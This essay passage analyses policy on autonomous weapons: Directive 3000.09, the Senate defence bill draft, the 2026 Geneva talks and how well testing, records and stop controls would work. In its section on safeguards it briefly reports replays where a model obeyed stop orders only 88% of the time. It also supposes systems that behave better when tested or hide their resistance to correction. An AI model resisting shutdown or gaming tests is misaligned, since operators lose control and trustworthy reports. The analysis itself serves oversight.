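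Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development begins and again before they enter service. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. Removing the approval step from a drone would count as such a change, even if the hardware stayed the same.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against fast or massed attacks. A Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify, so the directive requires less senior scrutiny of the kind of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption is understandable, because armies have used such defences for decades and need them quickly, and the systems must still pass tests. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

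The directive bans no particular weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when it came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). Outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss any specific weapon in the review process.

### A dispute over what counts as a weapon

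People often use the directive's terms loosely. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the policy keeps a human "in the loop", although the directive does not require one. Just Security describes such confusion as routine and recommends updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

There is also a substantive disagreement about whether the rules should cover targeting software. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The House committee's proposal to cover mission planning would also widen the scope of the rules. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, an analyst at the Hudson Institute called that proposal a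 "big change".

One could object that almost all staff software, even a digital map, influences targeting a little. Congress could limit the rule to software that proposes or ranks targets. But the narrower rule might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where the wrong label came from an old database, so the rule would need to cover the data as well.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. In early December the Pentagon's website still carried the 2023 text, so the revision is either late or unpublished.

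A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or left operators less room for judgment. The Patriot's history supports his concern, since tests had shown its software mistaking aircraft for missiles before the Tornado was lost, and nobody acted on the results.

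### The Senate committee's draft

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would put much of the directive into law and add to it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and have a way to intervene or end its attack.
- A fail-safe must let people take manual control.
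- The weapon must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.
- A central repository must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Neither AI nor autonomous technology may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Taken literally, the requirement for a way to end an attack would rule out drones with no radio link, the kind armies most want where jamming is heavy. How much the rule changes depends on whether a timer or a boundary set before launch meets the requirement.

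The draft also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The headline overstates the ban, because a weapon could still choose its own targets if someone had exercised enough judgment beforehand, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in different ways.

The draft also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which could mean only that somebody will take the blame. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee partly absorbed, begins its definition with "the ability of a human". That is a better starting point, because a Lavender reviewer with 20 seconds per name was responsible despite having very little ability to review the names.

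The committee passed the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to begin debating it, the last step that BillTrack50 (2026) records. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December, so none of these provisions is law, and the final version may change or drop them.

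### More autonomy, and a command to run it

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. That phrase comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that pairs it with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The two aims are compatible only if the Pentagon adds reviewers and testers as fast as it adds machines. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration has instead proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the operational testing office, which the draft relies on to check that autonomous weapons work.

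The draft also provides for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association describes this as a mandate, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* says the draft would only permit the Pentagon to create the command.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an armed service such as the Navy, and will both buy and use drones. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

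A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the Autonomous Warfare Command working. Its memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a choice of commander. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't provide it.

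The plan to link soldiers directly with engineers resembles Ding's remedy for the Patriot, whose designers seldom heard from its users. This contact could help engineers find faults earlier. But the mission in the memo is to build cheap drones quickly and in large numbers, so a fault can end up in thousands of drones before anyone reports it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and five protocols, which restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026.

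A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the main wording was in square brackets, which mark text that states haven't agreed on. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

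The conference told its expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the decision a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got what they had sought. Either country can stop the draft from becoming law.

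The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and held that the existing law of war covers these weapons. Russia's argument holds in some cases, since aiming a drone at a civilian petrol station is illegal whether a person or a machine guides it. The argument is weaker for an attack that was lawful at launch. Attackers have a duty to call off a strike that would cause excessive civilian harm, but that duty doesn't settle whether they may use a weapon that nobody can call off.

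Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist describes those states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

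### Judgment or control?

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Cove reports that 42 states endorsed this standard in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. British doctrine refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

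"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The important difference is between "control" and "judgment". A commander can finish judging before launch, whereas "control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does after launch. The officer who fired on the Tornado used judgment but had little meaningful control.

A treaty could make the phrase more useful by specifying what the person must be able to do. Jungherr and colleagues' conditions, such as understanding the system and being able to step in, would be a reasonable start. A court could then examine how much time and information an operator had, instead of debating what an adjective means.

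### Which failures would each measure catch?

| Measure | Failures it suits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and senior review | Malfunctions and some misspecified objectives | Trials that resemble real use |
| Incident repository | Malfunctions that recur | People who notice and report them |
| Records of targeting logic | Wrong labels, harmful orders and nominal review, after the event | Records that survive the attack |
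| Supervision and a means of termination | Any failure still in progress | Someone noticing in time, a working link and a system that complies |
| Manual control | Broken automation | A crew that has practised |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Any cause, for that one decision | Governments that obey it |

Testing can find common faults but struggles with rare ones. Suppose that the Pentagon wants 95% confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. It would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, since

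0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Few programmes can afford 3,000 live firings, so most trials would be simulations, which contain only the hazards their builders thought of. Testing is also less reliable when a system can detect a test and behave better during it. The directive's policy section requires protection against tampering by outsiders but does not specifically require checking whether the weapon itself resists being switched off.

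An incident repository could help with rare faults by combining the experience of many units. F-35 squadrons, for example, couldn't search one another's requests for help. The records of targeting logic would help investigators in cases like the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, where they couldn't establish whether Maven had helped select the strike that killed him. For attack drones that destroy their memory on impact, the military would have to keep a copy of the software and instructions or receive data during the flight.

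A stop control depends on several things going right. Suppose that an operator notices a wrong attack in time in half of all cases, and that the radio link works in 80% of those. If the weapon always obeys, the control prevents

0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, or 40% of wrong attacks.

In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 followed the order not to attack 88% of the time. If the weapon obeys at that rate, the figure falls to 35%. On these numbers, better warnings and radio links would help more than perfect obedience. But a system that resisted correction might also hide what it was doing, and then the operator would notice less often.

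Somebody must also have the authority to shut a model off. NSPM-11 bars AI companies from disabling models that the military has deployed unless the government approves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). This rule has a good reason behind it, since a company that cut off a model during a battle could get soldiers killed. But a developer may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in its own model. Requiring developers to warn the military at once, and giving a named officer the power to act on the warning, would meet both concerns.

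The nuclear ban works differently because it applies whether a failure would come from a sensor fault, a bad score or a revolt. But its scope is narrow. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would have complied, because officers in the bunker made the final decision. The warning system that Petrov doubted would have complied too. The draft also leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

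Technical safeguards do little about a harmful order. A drone trained to find propane tanks, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia attack, could pass every reliability test. Only limits on what people may attack or which weapons they may use address that kind of harm.

### Flexible national rules or a treaty

A government can write its own rules without a rival's consent, enforce them through its own officers and revise them when technology changes. It can also set different rules for different settings. Ray Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air but not in close combat on the ground, where a child beside a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. His *We Shot the Wrong People* draws on a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he authorised his men to fire at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

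The example is an odd one to use in support of human judgment, since the human was wrong. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he wants it to inform the decision rather than make it. His distinction between settings is a good argument for flexibility, because a single required level of human control would probably be too strict for a ship's gun or too lax for a weapon used on a street.

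Flexible rules are also easy to loosen. A president can order a rewrite in 90 days, and the department that wants the weapons also decides which ones are safe, mostly in secret. National rules don't restrict an opponent's weapons, and a government that fears falling behind could relax its own rules.

A treaty could reduce the disadvantage of restraint by binding both sides. It could also limit automatic retaliation to reduce the risk of a flash war. The main difficulty is verification. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a programmer can remove the approval step after the inspector leaves. Bans on visible conduct would be easier to check, though investigators would often struggle to prove how a drone had chosen its target.

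Løvold expects states that want a treaty to pursue it outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The mine treaty reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain its members for years and then lose the ones nearest to a war.

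Tighter national rules seem more useful for preventing malfunctions soon, because they can directly regulate design and testing. They are a poor answer to an arms race or to a government that wants to use the weapons against civilians. These approaches are compatible, and the Senate's list of requirements could serve as a draft for part of a treaty.

### What the rules leave out in supply and production

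Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, such as cargo drones, the F-35 logistics system and software that orders ammunition. If the House's extension became law, it would cover mission planning but not weapons production.

Some other rules apply beyond weapons. The 2026 defence act requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Guidance for writing military software with AI took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The Senate's incident repository might also cover logistics, since *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco) describes it as tracking when AI systems break down.

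These measures mostly check a model or software by itself. A parts-ordering program could pass such a check and still cause a shortage when it interacts with a supplier's program. Assessing the model also won't show that a contract rewards the wrong measure of readiness. Ordinary law on contracts, competition and workplace safety applies to the companies, but it wasn't written to ensure that people can still direct an automated industry.

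None of these rules requires a depot or shipyard to show that it can work without its software, or limits how much a program may order without human review. A spending limit would be simple to add and would stop a runaway order whatever caused it, as long as the software couldn't split the order into smaller ones.
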